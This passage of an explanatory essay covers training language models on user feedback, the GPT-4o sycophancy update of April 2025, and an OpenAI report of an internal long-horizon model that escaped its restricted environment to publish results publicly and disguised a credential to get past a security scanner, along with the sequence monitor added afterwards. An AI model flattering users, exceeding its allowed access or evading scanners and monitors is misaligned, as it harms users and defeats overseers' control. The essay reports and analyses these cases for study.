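OpenAI's o3 judged the models' answers against ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users, with access to each user's earlier conversations. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the original answers or the feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with both. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not require the users' follow-up messages. On AlpacaEval 2, which isn't tailored to particular users, the messages added almost nothing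 (35.2% with them, 34.7% without). This is roughly what we would expect if most corrections concern one person's wishes.

The benefit of live feedback also depended heavily on a reward model trained on stored preferences. Without filtering, training on the rewrites raised the score on the user-based test by only 2.5 points. The gain was 23.4 points when the researchers removed rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer, along with other poor examples. The filter presumably removed a lot of nonsense, but if reward models share the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in AI judges, it also removed some genuine corrections that only the user could have supplied.

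Ten people compared answers and preferred the model trained on users' follow-ups to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases. They weren't the users who had written the messages. They also didn't compare the model with the one trained on rewrites from scratch, so the study doesn't isolate the value of the complaints. The training conversations were only partly real, because the users' messages came from WildChat but Llama had written new answers to replace ChatGPT's. A complaint might therefore concern a fault that the new answer didn't have.

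Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on follow-up messages without a rewrite or a reward model. Their method compares how likely the model is to write each token of a reply before and after it has seen the user's reaction. The training signal for the i-th token is

A = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

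where x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the token and o is the user's next message. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains that the answer should have been YES or NO only. Suppose the model would put a comma after "YES" 60% of the time without the complaint and 5% of the time with it. The signal for the comma is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes it less likely. "YES" itself hardly changes.

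Unlike a thumbs-down or a preference pair, this signal shows which part of an answer the user objected to. The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations, a kind of data that developers usually throw away. Most of the replies in those conversations came from older OpenAI models. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose modestly for all four models, by 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B and by 0.9 to 2.6 points for the others. Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and programming questions.

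The method also relies on how the model interprets the complaint. The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the hidden reward of the user who is talking. That is a good aim when the user wants a shorter answer. But if a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model becomes less likely to write "Canberra" after reading this, training will make the right answer less likely for everyone.

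### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this danger with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

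The company had trained the update with several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing the weights can weaken a signal's influence even if every score stays the same. Suppose a user announces a plan to leave a secure job with no savings. A frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected user rating, while an enthusiastic one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply has the higher combined score, 0.80 to 0.58. With equal weights, the enthusiastic reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

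A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records how a user feels about an answer at the time. A user may approve of an enthusiastic reply but regret acting on it a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Praise in conversations can also mislead because users sometimes praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues saw this in examples they read, and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. A developer who rewarded every answer that users praised would reward some of these answers. Paid raters' approval isn't safe to rely on alone either, since the 2019 summarisers learned to copy sentences because paid raters preferred them.

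OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

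The users in this trial were judging the new version itself, so their labels were up to date. That didn't help, because the problem was the kind of behaviour people reward. The testers had spent time talking to the model and knew OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour. Their impressions were vague and hard to quantify, but they were the only part of the review that correctly suggested a problem.

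It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI had judged each change beneficial when tested alone. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have had to train the same update with and without them and release both versions to similar groups of users. OpenAI reports no such comparison and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The company also chooses which cases to describe. This one happened in public, and OpenAI is much less likely to report in detail on updates where the ratings did no harm or did harm that nobody noticed.

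### How quickly people can step in

About two days after fully releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI saw that it had gone wrong. Late that Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

None of these steps involved learning from the complaints. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, or roughly one every ten weeks, so users would have waited much longer if their complaints had only gone into the next update. Retraining every few days would shorten that wait, but it would also leave less time to discover that users' approval was pulling the model in the wrong direction. In this case, discovering that took longer than the small trial allowed.

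Even correct and immediate feedback can make matters worse if the system misuses it. In the 2019 run with the reversed reward, the raters' low marks taught the policy to write what they disliked. A simple fluency check wouldn't have caught the error, because although a reversed reward usually produces gibberish, the KL penalty was also reversed, which kept the text fluent.

People have more time to step in when an agent runs for longer, but they also have much more to watch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Staff were using it on a limited scale when it began to get around restrictions. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them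 on a public site. In another, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

During the second manoeuvre, the model stated in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner, so a person reading along could have stopped it. But such a model is meant to work for hours or days without anyone reading along. OpenAI's existing controls examined actions one at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others, so a series of acceptable actions could still lead to an outcome the user would never have approved.

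The company paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added an automatic monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to evade a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The monitor substitutes for a person in watching the model, so people give live feedback only when it alerts them.

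How well these pauses work depends on how often the monitor is right. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 sessions go wrong, and the monitor pauses 9 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. Users will see about 59 pauses, of which 50 are false alarms. If they get used to false alarms and dismiss a third of the correct warnings too, only 6 of the 10 bad sessions end in time. OpenAI found that its first version interrupted people too often and has been adjusting the monitor since.

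To test the safeguards, the company replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, but gives no rates. The company rated all the missed actions as low severity, though others might have rated one of them as more severe, a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out first. The replays also couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and the model might have behaved better in some replays even without a monitor.

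OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before its report. This is encouraging, but the company had changed the model, the tests and the monitor together, and no similar group of staff kept using the old version. It is therefore unclear which change helped, or whether those weeks would have passed without serious evasion anyway.

Later that summer OpenAI interrupted training itself. Constellation Research's article *OpenAI* quotes the company as announcing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause: an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill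 in cyberattacks. A pause in training also stops a reward signal from shaping the model any further, whether that signal comes from raters, a reward model or an automatic check. But only someone with authority over the whole project can order one, and the raters in 2019 couldn't stop even a single run.
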